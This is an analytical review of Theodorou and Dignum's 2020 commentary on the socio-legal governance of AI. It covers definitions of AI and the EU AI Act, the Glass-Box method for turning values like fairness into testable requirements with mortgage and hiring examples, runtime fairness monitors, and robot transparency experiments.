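# Theodorou and Dignum on the ethical and socio-legal governance of AI

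## What the commentary argued and the debate it entered

"Towards ethical and socio-legal governance in AI" is a short commentary by Andreas Theodorou and Virginia Dignum, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020. They discuss how to move from general statements of ethics to socio-legal governance, which means steering AI through standards, law, organisational policy and social practice, alongside technical measures. Both then worked at Umeå University in Sweden. Dignum, a computer scientist who had earlier researched organisations of software agents, was a professor there and sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Theodorou had come from the University of Bath, where he wrote a doctoral thesis on transparency as a route to AI governance.

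The commentary is three pages long, according to its citation in Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum's *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022). Its text was not available, so this account relies on two of Theodorou's lectures, *Towards AI Governance* and the earlier *Responsible AI with Black, White, and Glass Boxes*, and on the authors' companion papers. Two slides that appear in both lectures cite the commentary as their source.

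### The guidelines it answered

By the time the commentary came out, many ethics documents about AI already existed. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch kept an inventory of them, which held 83 documents in July 2019, when Krafft, Young and colleagues used it for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020). Such documents consist mostly of high-level guidelines, which are non-binding statements of general values, such as fairness or transparency, that do not explain how to meet them.

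The central European text was the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the European Commission had appointed in June 2018. It set out seven requirements for AI systems: transparency, accountability, human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and good data governance, fairness (which includes diversity and non-discrimination), and the well-being of society and the environment. Theodorou discussed these alongside two other texts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wanted AI that benefits people and the planet, respects the rule of law and human rights, and is transparent, robust and safe, with organisations and individuals accountable for how it works. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, phrased many of its points as open questions, such as how to ensure that autonomous systems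 do not infringe human rights.

The guidelines clearly overlap, and Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, measured how much by comparing 21 of the major ones issue by issue. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21, and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15. The documents ranged from 75 words (Microsoft) to more than 100,000 (the IEEE), yet only two offered any technical explanation, and both kept it brief. The sample was incomplete because Hagendorff left out most company policies and documents with a purely national scope. Hagendorff also asked whether guidelines affect what people in AI decide and answered "No, most often not", based more on theoretical argument than on measurement.

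### The basic concepts

The Umeå group was concerned that the values on such lists were far from anything one could check. A value is an abstract good, such as fairness. A norm interprets that value in a context, so fairness in recruitment might mean equal opportunity. A requirement is a condition that someone can check on a system, for instance that women and men receive job offers at the same rate over a set number of decisions. Each step in this example, which is Theodorou's, involves a choice. Another employer or country might interpret fairness differently, and a system that met the requirements of one interpretation could fail those of another. Of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed, only two discussed cultural differences, and those were successive versions of the same IEEE document. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) turned the move from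 values to requirements into a method for checking a system's inputs and outputs.

Transparency, responsibility and accountability are easily confused. Transparency means showing the people who use, regulate or are affected by a system what influences its decisions. In Theodorou's demanding version, people should be able to get, whenever they ask, an accurate account of the system's goals, its progress towards them, its sensory inputs and any unexpected behaviour. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the system, and it stays with the people involved in the chain from design to use because, as Theodorou puts it, "we are moral agents, never the machines". Accountability goes further, requiring someone to explain and justify a decision, and to bear consequences or make amends if it was wrong.

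In this scheme, transparency is a tool for finding out what went wrong, so that people can assign responsibility and hold someone to account. The HLEG includes transparency and accountability as two of the seven items on its list, but the list alone does not show that transparency is supposed to serve accountability.

### The argument about definitions

Like the values in the guidelines, the term "AI" needs interpreting. Theodorou credits the commentary with distinguishing three uses of it. The first is a computational technology that infers patterns, and possibly draws conclusions, from data. The second is the field of research that studies how machines can adapt, interact and act autonomously. This is the original meaning and still the predominant one in academia. The third is an autonomous entity, as when people speak of "an" AI. This use is the most common in the media and in science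 fiction, but Theodorou and Dignum call it the most incorrect of the three, and add that it brings a dystopian picture of magic powers and a desire to conquer the world.

Theodorou and Dignum argue that the lack of definitions causes three harms: policy bodies keep rewriting similar high-level statements, loopholes open for people to exploit, and the public's misconceptions grow, with talk of "true AI" and "superintelligence". During review, the manuscript was titled "What are the AI ethics guidelines guiding?", which is blunter than the published title and probably better conveys the complaint that nobody can tell which systems a guideline covers if its central term is undefined. There was some practical support for this complaint. Companies that the group and its partners interviewed in autumn 2019 about the HLEG's assessment list found definitions missing there too.

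The slides assert these harms without arguing for them, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

Missing definitions may well contribute to the repeated rewriting of guidelines, but it would be surprising if they were the main cause. Hagendorff's counts show that the guidelines repeat one another, but Hagendorff explains their production differently. A company that publishes its own principles can suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and that no specific law is needed. The most popular values are also ones for which engineers already have, or can develop, technical fixes. An agreed definition of AI would change neither incentive.

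The data on loopholes and misconceptions are better. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019, with 98 and 86 respondents, and then coded the definitions of AI in 40 English-language policy documents from the AlgorithmWatch inventory. They used a scheme from a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, which separates definitions that compare machines with humans from definitions that measure them against an ideal, such as correct inference or achieving a specified goal.

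Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the other documents, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. By contrast, 72% of the researchers who wrote their own definition gave one of the ideal type. Only 18 researchers wrote a definition, but the second survey, which offered ready-made definitions to choose from, produced a similar figure of 65%. A cruder test, a search for the word "human", found it in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

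The same study cites earlier research which found that city government employees did not count automated licence-plate readers, or software that compares booking photographs, as AI. Among the surveyed researchers, 80% counted the plate readers as AI and 74% counted the photograph software. An official who does not think of a plate reader as AI will not apply an AI rule to it, so the system goes unregulated. This is a slightly different problem from the one Theodorou and Dignum describe, because nobody has to exploit anything for it to happen.

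Two of the findings are awkward for the commentary, though. The researchers rated six technologies without being given a definition of AI, and they still largely agreed on five of them. (The exception was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI.) Apparently people can agree on cases without agreeing on a definition. And 42% of the researchers thought an existential threat to humanity was a relevant issue for AI research, against 82% for economic inequality and 83% for oppression and discrimination. Since a large minority of experts shared the concern in 2019, "superintelligence" is a contestable example of a public misconception.

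### Whether law should use the word at all

Theodorou's lecture calls for "concrete definitions", the natural remedy if undefined terms do harm. Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, sees much the same problem but gives the opposite advice. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which he later revised to cover the EU's 2021 draft law, Schuett (2019) argues that policy makers should not use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers.

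Schuett derives six tests for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles and from good legislative practice. The definition must not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, meaning that officials can apply it with little effort, and flexible enough to survive technical change. He argues that existing definitions of AI fail the first three tests. A definition based on achieving goals covers harmless game-playing programs but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. Definitions that refer to human intelligence rely on a concept whose meaning is disputed. Schuett considers it debatable whether existing definitions are understandable and practicable, and finds that they pass only the test of flexibility.

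Schuett proposes starting from the risk instead. A legislator would name a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning), an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as making decisions without a human), and preferably combine them, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning. These elements are more precise, but in his assessment none of the three reliably covers every case that needs regulation on its own. He acknowledges that his scoring is subjective.

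In reply to the objection that courts deal with vague terms all the time, Schuett argues that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it. That seems right for legislation, but it matters less for an organisation writing its own policy. Theodorou's advice is easiest to defend there, because a company can define "AI" or "fair" for its own projects without waiting for wider agreement. Few seem to do so. Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, studied the policies of ten European news outlets and ten universities on generative AI, and note that exact definitions are rare.

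### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The EU kept the term "artificial intelligence" in its AI Act, which applies only to systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that definition down into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments.

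Adaptation is optional under the Act's definition, and ordinary software can meet most of the other criteria, so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, along with several kinds of simple program, such as a database filter, a chess program that searches moves with fixed rules, and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

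Much of this wording is now used internationally. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects official definitions that describe AI in terms of varying degrees of autonomy, including those from the OECD, UNESCO, the US standards institute NIST, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, South Korea and China. Krafft and colleagues had recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, partly because its phrase "human-defined objectives" attributed the goals to people. The AI Act refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", without specifying that humans define them.

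The agreement on terms that Theodorou and Dignum found lacking now largely exists, but it has not settled which systems the terms cover. Credit scoring, which the AI Act lists among its high-risk uses, illustrates the problem. Lenders often score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the current AI boom. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, written with Tabea Naeven, Poretschkin (2026) finds that the official texts are inconsistent on whether such a system infers. A recital of the Act states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission's guidelines, however, exclude certain systems that involve regression from the definition on the ground that they can infer but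 do not go beyond basic data processing.

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale for how much the data, rather than the designers, determine the way a system turns inputs into outputs. At level 0, people write every rule. At level 1, the data only set the numbers in a fixed formula. At level 2, the data select among options people have prepared, and at level 3 they shape the structure itself. At level 4, which includes neural networks, they also shape the features the system uses.

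They then built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, an algorithm divided variables such as income into bands and chose which variables to keep. For the other, people did both by hand. The final model in both was a logistic regression. The automated version reaches level 3 and the manual one only level 1, yet they performed almost identically. They scored 0.852 and 0.850 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

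On one reading of the guidelines, the automated scorecard is AI and the manual one is not, although an applicant would hardly notice the difference. A lender that wanted to stay outside the Act could try drawing the bands by hand. This is a clear loophole, and it exists under a definition that legislators spent years negotiating. The commentary was right that loose terms create openings, but a definition also leaves openings, because people can arrange to fall just outside it.

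The history of the text also supports part of Schuett's argument. The 2021 draft had an annex of techniques that included general statistical methods, and critics objected that it would cover much conventional software. Schuett called that draft's definition an "empty shell" because the annex and the list of high-risk uses determined what would be regulated. The final Act dropped the annex, so the definition now matters more than it did when he wrote, but the list of high-risk uses remains. The definition limits which systems the Act can cover, while risk determines most of what it requires of them. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

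### The same dispute over "agentic AI"

Theodorou and Dignum least liked the use of "AI" to mean an autonomous entity. Developers have since begun to sell a counterpart, "agents", which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, databases or email, without asking a person to confirm each step. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) searched eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks for a definition of agentic AI and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. The AI Act does not mention agentic AI and treats agents like any other AI system.

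Osmond and Jego object to the descriptions of agentic AI that official bodies have given. Some attribute reasoning and judgement to the software, which they think leads regulators to look for the machine's supposed intentions instead of things an auditor can inspect, such as which databases the developer has let it write to. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Osmond and Jego call this an error, since a single model that can run code and change a live database can already do damage. This point is hard to dispute, but their objection to human vocabulary is harder to sustain because their own definition describes the system as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

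In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025), Virginia Dignum and her Umeå colleague Frank Dignum take another position in this dispute. They hold that agency emerges only in relation to others, human or artificial. They consider a system that acts alone, without norms, commitments or ways to negotiate, merely autonomous, and say that calling it "agentic" is a "misnomer". Osmond and Jego would call the same system agentic as soon as it has tools and a loop to run in. They disagree partly because the Dignums describe what a system would need to deserve the name, while Osmond and Jego want to identify systems that can cause harm. A regulator deciding which systems to inspect needs a definition based on harm, because many dangerous systems would not meet the Dignums' criteria.

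## Turning values into requirements that can be tested

In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and Dignum leave it to the people responsible for a system to define "fair", but ask them to write the definition down in enough detail that someone can check the system against it. This approach belongs to Design for Values, a family of methods in which designers first identify the values at stake, then decide how to handle the moral choices (for instance, through an algorithm, user control or regulation), and finally link each value to specific functions of the system.

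The glass box surrounds a system that may itself be a black box, such as a neural network or software whose owner keeps the code secret. Auditors look only at the system's inputs and outputs and check whether they stay within stated limits.

### From a value to a requirement

The work begins with an interpretation stage, which uses two relations. The first is "X counts as Y in context C", a formula that goes back to the philosopher John Searle. For example, a bank might decide that asking mortgage customers only for what they already tell the tax agency counts as respecting their privacy. The second is "X is done for the sake of Y". For the sake of that privacy norm, the bank might build an application form that accepts only tax-agency data.

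The two relations differ in strength. "Counts as" means that meeting the norm is enough to satisfy the value, at least for anyone who accepts the context. "For the sake of" only indicates a purpose, and people often act for the sake of a goal without reaching it.

The result is a hierarchy with values at the top and testable requirements at the bottom. A bank customer who disagrees with how the bank interprets privacy can point to the exact link in the hierarchy they reject.

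The logic predates the method. *Modal logic investigations in the semantics of counts-as*, by Grossi, Meyer and Frank Dignum, had already treated statements of the form "A counts as B" as classifications that hold only relative to a context. *Formal Models Needed?!*, a later lecture by Virginia Dignum, explains why the computation is manageable. A context is a set of assumptions, and A counts as B there when "if A then B" follows from those assumptions by ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Standard logic solvers can check this in reasonable time. For example, suppose a bank assumes that a form that covers only tax data limits disclosure, and that limited disclosure respects privacy. The form then counts as respecting privacy, but it no longer does if a stricter bank drops the second assumption.

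In the observation stage, auditors test the system against the requirements by formal verification, simulation or live monitoring. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) describes how each observation makes a bottom-level statement true or false, which then logically determines which norms and values the system has met, and in which contexts. If the system keeps failing a requirement, people can change either the system or the requirement. They need to be able to change requirements because some turn out to be badly chosen, but this also lets a bank pass its own test by rewriting it.

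### A bank decides on mortgages

*Governance by Glass-Box* distinguishes fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time, since a bank should not change its policy overnight without warning.

Two norms cover the bank and the customer. The bank should grant a mortgage if the loan is below 70% of the property's execution value, because it could then recover its money and costs by selling the property after a default. It should also grant one if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. In an invented example, a couple earns $4,000 a month and wants to borrow $130,000 against a home with an execution value of $200,000, paying $1,100 a month. The loan is 65% of the execution value and the payments are 27.5% of their income, so they satisfy both norms.

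The income norm forbids the bank to refuse an affordable loan on grounds of income, but the bank may still lend to a rich customer whose payments exceed 30% of income. Someone who borrows 90% of the property's value, with payments at 20% of income, passes one norm and fails the other. The bank's obligation to lend then depends on whether the people who built the hierarchy joined the two norms with "and" or "or".

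Suppose the couple are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its present level, or $3,000. The same payments would then take almost 37% of their income. Fairness to the bank is a reason for them to mention this, but privacy is a reason not to require it, and their plans may change anyway. The tax-agency norm is a compromise that gives the bank solid financial information without telling it about the baby. Another bank could ask for less and lend more cautiously. Aler Tubella and her co-authors claim only that their norm makes the trade-off visible, not that it is the best one.

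For fairness between customers, Theodorou and Dignum suggest that people in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within $100 a month of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. They point out that the choice of what to compare can introduce bias. A bank that looks at expected income over ten years instead of one will favour people with permanent jobs.

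Another problem with the rule is that it would prevent a bank with enough customers from using an income threshold. A customer who earns $3,000 is similar to one who earns $3,100, who is similar to one who earns $3,200, and so on. If every similar pair must get the same decision, everyone in the age bracket who wants the same loan must get the same answer, whatever they earn. A rule for interest rates could avoid this by letting small differences in income lead to small differences in the rate, but a yes-or-no decision that depends on income has to change from one answer to the other at some point.

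Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, offer a partial solution by applying the requirement only to decisions that a system has made. Their monitor stores past cases, raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs, and lists the conflicting cases for a person to examine. A large bank would still get alarms about cases near its threshold, but it could treat them as cases to review.

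The Glass-Box paper warned that comparing each decision with all earlier ones would be very inefficient, since 10,000 decisions already require about 50 million comparisons. But Gupta and colleagues ran monitors over a sequence of 10.5 million decisions. On image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters, their tool took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision to find violations. Exhaustive comparison was the fastest method on the standard benchmarks, which are fairly small. A mortgage lender can easily wait a few seconds, so the hard part is deciding which applicants count as similar.

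### How tight the box should be

A box that is too rough may block acceptable decisions, while one that is too specific leaves the system little room to adapt. *Governance by Glass-Box* illustrates the difficulty with two limits on mortgage interest: 1.5 times the central bank's rate, and that rate plus 2 percentage points.

| Central bank rate | Limit at 1.5 times the rate | Limit at the rate plus 2 points |
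|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% | 12% |

At 0%, the first limit leaves the bank no margin, so it must lend without interest, stop lending or break the norm. The second limit is "too loose", as the paper suggests it may be, only at low rates. The two limits are equal at 4%, and above that the second is stricter. At 10%, the second allows a margin of 2 points, while the first allows 5.

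So a change in the central bank's rate can change which rule protects customers better, even though nobody has changed their mind about fairness. Neither limit addresses fairness between customers. With a central bank rate of 4%, both would let the bank charge one of two similar customers 4.5% and the other 6%.

### The hiring test

In Theodorou's recruitment example, fairness means equal opportunity. The system's output should give women and men job offers at equal rates, so P(job | female) should equal P(job | male) after every N decisions. The system must also not receive the candidate's gender as input. If the test fails, the employer can block the system's decisions (a "cut-off") or report the problem (a "flag-out").

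The figures in the following examples are invented. An employer considers 200 applicants, 80 women and 120 men, and makes offers to 20 women and 30 men. Both offer rates are 25%, so the system passes. The next 200 applicants also include 80 women and 120 men, but this time 16 women and 30 men get offers. The rates are now 20% for women and 25% for men, so the system fails.

It probably should not fail on that evidence. If each applicant independently had a 25% chance, the gap between the two rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from luck alone. With 20,000 applicants in the same proportions, the standard deviation would drop to about 0.6 points, and a 5-point gap would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. But by then the system would already have made decisions about 8,000 women.

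Exact equality is therefore the wrong requirement. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, use the standard version with a tolerance ε:

|P(job | female) − P(job | male)| ≤ ε

The employer does not have to wait for a fixed N either. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that update an estimate of the gap, with an error bound, after every observation. Baumeister and colleagues tested their monitor on real records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found COMPAS's bias against Black defendants only by analysing past predictions, whereas the monitor could detect it early.

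Leaving gender out of the input is meant to promote equal opportunity, but the system may infer gender from other information, and better statistics do not fix that problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 versions of 100 neutral CVs without names by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. Language models inferred gender, mainly from hobbies and activities, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.911 to 0.980. Across the 18 models, the hiring results favoured CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the differences between genders were smaller than those between ethnic groups.

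The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so these scores probably overstate what a model could infer from an ordinary CV. *Beyond the Name* (2026) supports this caution, since the models scored perfectly when cues were prominent and their scores differed only when cues were faint. However, the problem also appears without planted hobbies. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be recovered from German CVs written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

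This is a good reason to test outputs as well, as Theodorou does. To do that, the employer needs to know each applicant's gender, keep it from the recruitment system and give it to the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) states the general condition for AI agents, which is that a monitor's view of a system must retain the information on which the property being tested depends. A privacy norm that stopped the employer from recording gender would make this fairness norm impossible to test.

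Even a reliable comparison of offer rates may measure the wrong thing. If 40 of the 80 women among the first 200 applicants are qualified but only 30 of the 120 men are, and all the offers go to qualified people, the system still passes with an offer rate of 25% for each gender. Yet every qualified man gets an offer and only half of the qualified women do. The Glass-Box paper names another reading of equal opportunity, equalised odds, which compares women and men within the qualified group and within the unqualified group. The system would fail that test. The test is hard to apply because someone must judge who is qualified, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

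A system can also fail a test of equal overall rates even though it treats women and men alike in each job. Suppose an employer makes offers to 40% of applicants for engineering jobs and 10% for marketing jobs, regardless of gender. If 20 women and 80 men apply for engineering, and 60 women and 40 men apply for marketing, the overall rates are 17.5% for women and 30% for men. Baumeister and colleagues discuss this effect, known as Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to compare rates within each job, but that works only if the job is a legitimate reason for the difference. If recruiters steer women towards marketing, comparing rates within each job hides the unfairness.

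Passing the test therefore shows that a system meets one interpretation of fairness, but it is not clear from the formula which one. In her later lecture, Dignum lists the same equation under the norm "Equality" instead of "Equal opportunity", refers to Dutch instead of European law, and leaves out the requirement about inputs. She also warns that an implementation does not "solve" ethics and is a solution for only one possible interpretation in one context. This warning is more careful than the abstract of the 2019 paper, which refers to a "guarantee" that a system inside the box adheres to the value.

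### Checking systems while they run

The group's logic starts from statements that are already true or false, so somebody has to produce them first. *Auditing the Moral Bounds of AI Systems*, a thesis that implements the observation stage, describes this step as difficult. The thesis uses statistical models to turn the inputs and outputs of a classifier that predicts reoffending into logical statements about fairness. The implementation works for a relevant class of cases but loses some of the generality that makes the Glass-Box attractive in theory.

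This step is harder still for language models because their outputs are free text. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label events, such as "the customer has paid" or "the assistant has shipped the product". A program then checks the order of events against a rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Small models used as labellers matched or beat the strongest models asked to judge the whole record themselves. Language models were less accurate at reasoning about the order of events when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules. But the method depends on correct labels, because the program will approve a shipment if the model wrongly labels the customer as having paid.

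Rules about time also need careful wording. One example in the paper is the rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. No finite record can show that a company has broken this rule, because the company could still pay later. An auditor who wants to catch late payment has to add a deadline, which is one more interpretation of the rule.

A monitor that only reports violations doesn't prevent the harm, so several groups have added ways to intervene. Alamdari and colleagues predict likely violations and change an agent's inputs or outputs beforehand, which significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance. Blocking is simple when a single action breaks a rule, but it is less obvious what to block when the rule concerns offer rates, because the violation lies in the whole series of decisions rather than in any single rejection. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026)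 handles this case by intervening in decisions during deployment, with high-probability guarantees over short periods and further guarantees in the long run.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforce social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules on a robot that helps diabetic patients in rehabilitation. Their nine rules can have exceptions, and later exceptions override earlier ones. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

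Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot, and the checks take negligible extra time. This helps with a problem that the Glass-Box paper raises, that systems, values and norms all change, but it does not show when a rule has become outdated. The order of the rules also reflects a moral choice, because the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, to avoid needless interruptions. De Sanctis and her co-authors accept that severe problems need separate handling.

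The Umeå group has extended the method to the people around a system. Verdiesen and colleagues apply it to military surveillance drones and assume that the operator has no contact with the drone in flight. Their requirements therefore cover what happens before and after the flight, including authorisation, safety checks and human review of the data. Because thorough checks can delay operations, Verdiesen and colleagues allow an organisation to perform some checks at random intervals or to modify the requirement. The study illustrates a concept but does not test it in the field.

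*Let it RAIN for Social Good* deals with two limits of the original method. Experts have to repeat the interpretation for every application, possibly with different results, and the requirements cover only what can be measured technically. RAIN, short for Responsible AI Norms, stores norms for reuse. Each norm links a value, a group of people and a feature of the system, for example privacy, end users and the handling of personal data. Assessors check a new application against the norms that match its features, using automatic tests or questionnaires. A category's score is its worst result, so a company cannot make up for a serious failure by doing well on something less relevant.

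Reusing norms saves work, but it also spreads the judgement of whoever first wrote them. *Governance by Glass-Box* calls for all stakeholders to take part in the interpretation, and for a record of who took part and how they decided. It gives no rule for resolving disagreements between them. In the mortgage example, the bank that owns the system, the customer and the next customer in line all have different interests.

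## How transparency supports accountability

A customer who thinks a bank broke its own rules when it refused a mortgage needs to know what happened and who must answer for it. In Theodorou and Dignum's account, the organisation documents everything from its written policy to the system's daily use, so that people can trace a decision. Auditors use those records to find out what went wrong and why, and a person or organisation then answers for it.

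Theodorou adds that the threat of legal liability motivates organisations to show due diligence, and that their policies, decisions and systems are the evidence for it. But the threat could also lead a company that expects to lose in court to keep few records, leaving auditors with little evidence to examine.

The scheme draws on Dignum's principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency, known as ART. As Cranefield and Oren (2026) quote her in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, transparency includes, besides explanation, the governance of a system's data and the ability to reproduce how the system decides and learns. Responsibility is a chain that links a system's actions to all the decisions its stakeholders made. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a study of companies that starts from ART, adds that responsibility is mainly internal, whereas developers owe accountability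 to others. A developer may feel responsible for a bad decision that nobody asks about. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) explains that transparency comes first because nobody can establish why a system malfunctioned, or who is responsible, without understanding how it works.

Transparency is necessary for accountability, but it may not be enough. Cranefield and Oren discuss Jonathan Fox's review of the evidence on human institutions, which concluded that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. An institution that only publishes information is not yet accountable, because accountability begins when someone can demand an answer. Fox counts it as complete only when someone can also impose a sanction or require compensation.

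### Why the machine never answers

Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, define a moral agent as one that a society holds responsible for its own actions. They stress that societies differ on who qualifies, for example in the age at which a person may vote, marry or fight in a war. On this definition, a society could make a robot a moral agent by treating it as one. So when Theodorou insists that machines are never moral agents, he is recommending that societies not treat them that way, rather than reporting a fact about machines.

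Bryson and Theodorou's argument for the recommendation is that law works mostly by dissuasion, and penalties against machines would deter nothing. Imprisoning a killer gives the victim's partner back nothing like what they lost, but the prospect of prison deters others because people dread pain, isolation and loss. Bryson and Theodorou think nobody can build a machine that suffers as pervasively as people do. They compare penalizing machines to setting up a shell company, which separates the people who decide what a company does from those who would suffer if it did wrong.

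The argument relies mostly on the comparison with shell companies. Even if a robot could suffer, punishing it would spare the people who chose to deploy it.

Accountability also has to help people repair harm and prevent further errors, not just find someone to blame. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, imagine a military system that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and attacks it. They want people to address the error, make amends where possible and always use what happened to prevent other errors, since the damage itself can't be undone.

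### Watching a robot decide

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested whether people understand a robot better when they can watch its decisions. Their robot, a small tracked vehicle, searched a pen for humans. It had six "drives", in order of priority: sleep to save the battery, protect the motors, scan ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid a nearby obstacle, and roam. A program called ABOD3 drew the drives as a diagram and highlighted each one as it became active.

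*What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes the first experiment as a small pilot. In it, 45 people (40 according to Theodorou's slides) watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half also saw the display. In the second experiment, from *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself. Viewers described in their own words what the robot was for, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group the viewer was in.

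| | Video, no display | Video, with display | In person, no display | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The researchers give the accuracy scale as 0 to 6 in both experiments. But in the second they also counted a question about why the robot stopped, which they had dropped from the first as ambiguous, so the maximum there should have been 8.

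Differences this large would rarely arise by luck (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013), which suggests that the display helped, but the samples are too small to show by how much. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.6 points for the video and 0.7 to 2.6 in person. In Bristol, the researchers switched the display on and off over three days instead of assigning each visitor at random. The visitors who saw it were eight years younger on average and included more people with science or engineering degrees (9 of 27, against 5 of 28), which may explain part of the gap.

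People also overestimated how well they understood the robot. Among those who saw the video without the display, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, yet the group's mean score was less than a third of the maximum. This matters for accountability because someone who wrongly believes they understand a system has no reason to ask for an explanation. The display did not solve the problem, as one viewer with a technical degree who had seen it still thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket.

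The researchers had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. Instead, more people who watched the video with the display thought the robot was thinking, although the effect was not significant among those who saw the robot in person. Theodorou's doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, reports that people with live information saw robots as less human-like across three studies, but the video result suggests the opposite.

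None of these viewers had to work out why something had gone wrong, as an auditor does. The robot was also an easy case, because its designers had written its six drives by hand and had only a short list to display. A neural network has no such list. Theodorou accepts that black boxes are sometimes inevitable, and for those he relies on traceable decisions and checks of inputs and outputs, such as the Glass-Box method.

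Even when a system can report everything, people may not be able to use the information. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson note that a robot's plan may call its elements thousands of times a minute. A developer may need to trace one action back to a sensor reading, whereas a user may want only a progress bar. They therefore recommend letting people choose the level of detail.

### When an explanation attracts blame

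Wilson and Theodorou (2019), in *Slam the Brakes*, put people in a virtual-reality car that had to hit one of two pedestrians. *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, an earlier abstract about the simulation, explains that the choice depended on the pedestrians' occupation, body size and gender. One group was falsely told that a human was driving. The second was told that the car drove itself. The third was told the same, and after each crash the car also told them which characteristics had determined its choice.

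People blamed the car that explained itself more than the supposed human (a mean of 3.0 from 18 people, against 2.07 from 15; p = 0.02). The 95% interval for that gap is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.7 points. The slides also show only the statistically significant results from a questionnaire with many items, and enough comparisons will produce a few such differences by chance. The result justifies little more than a larger study.

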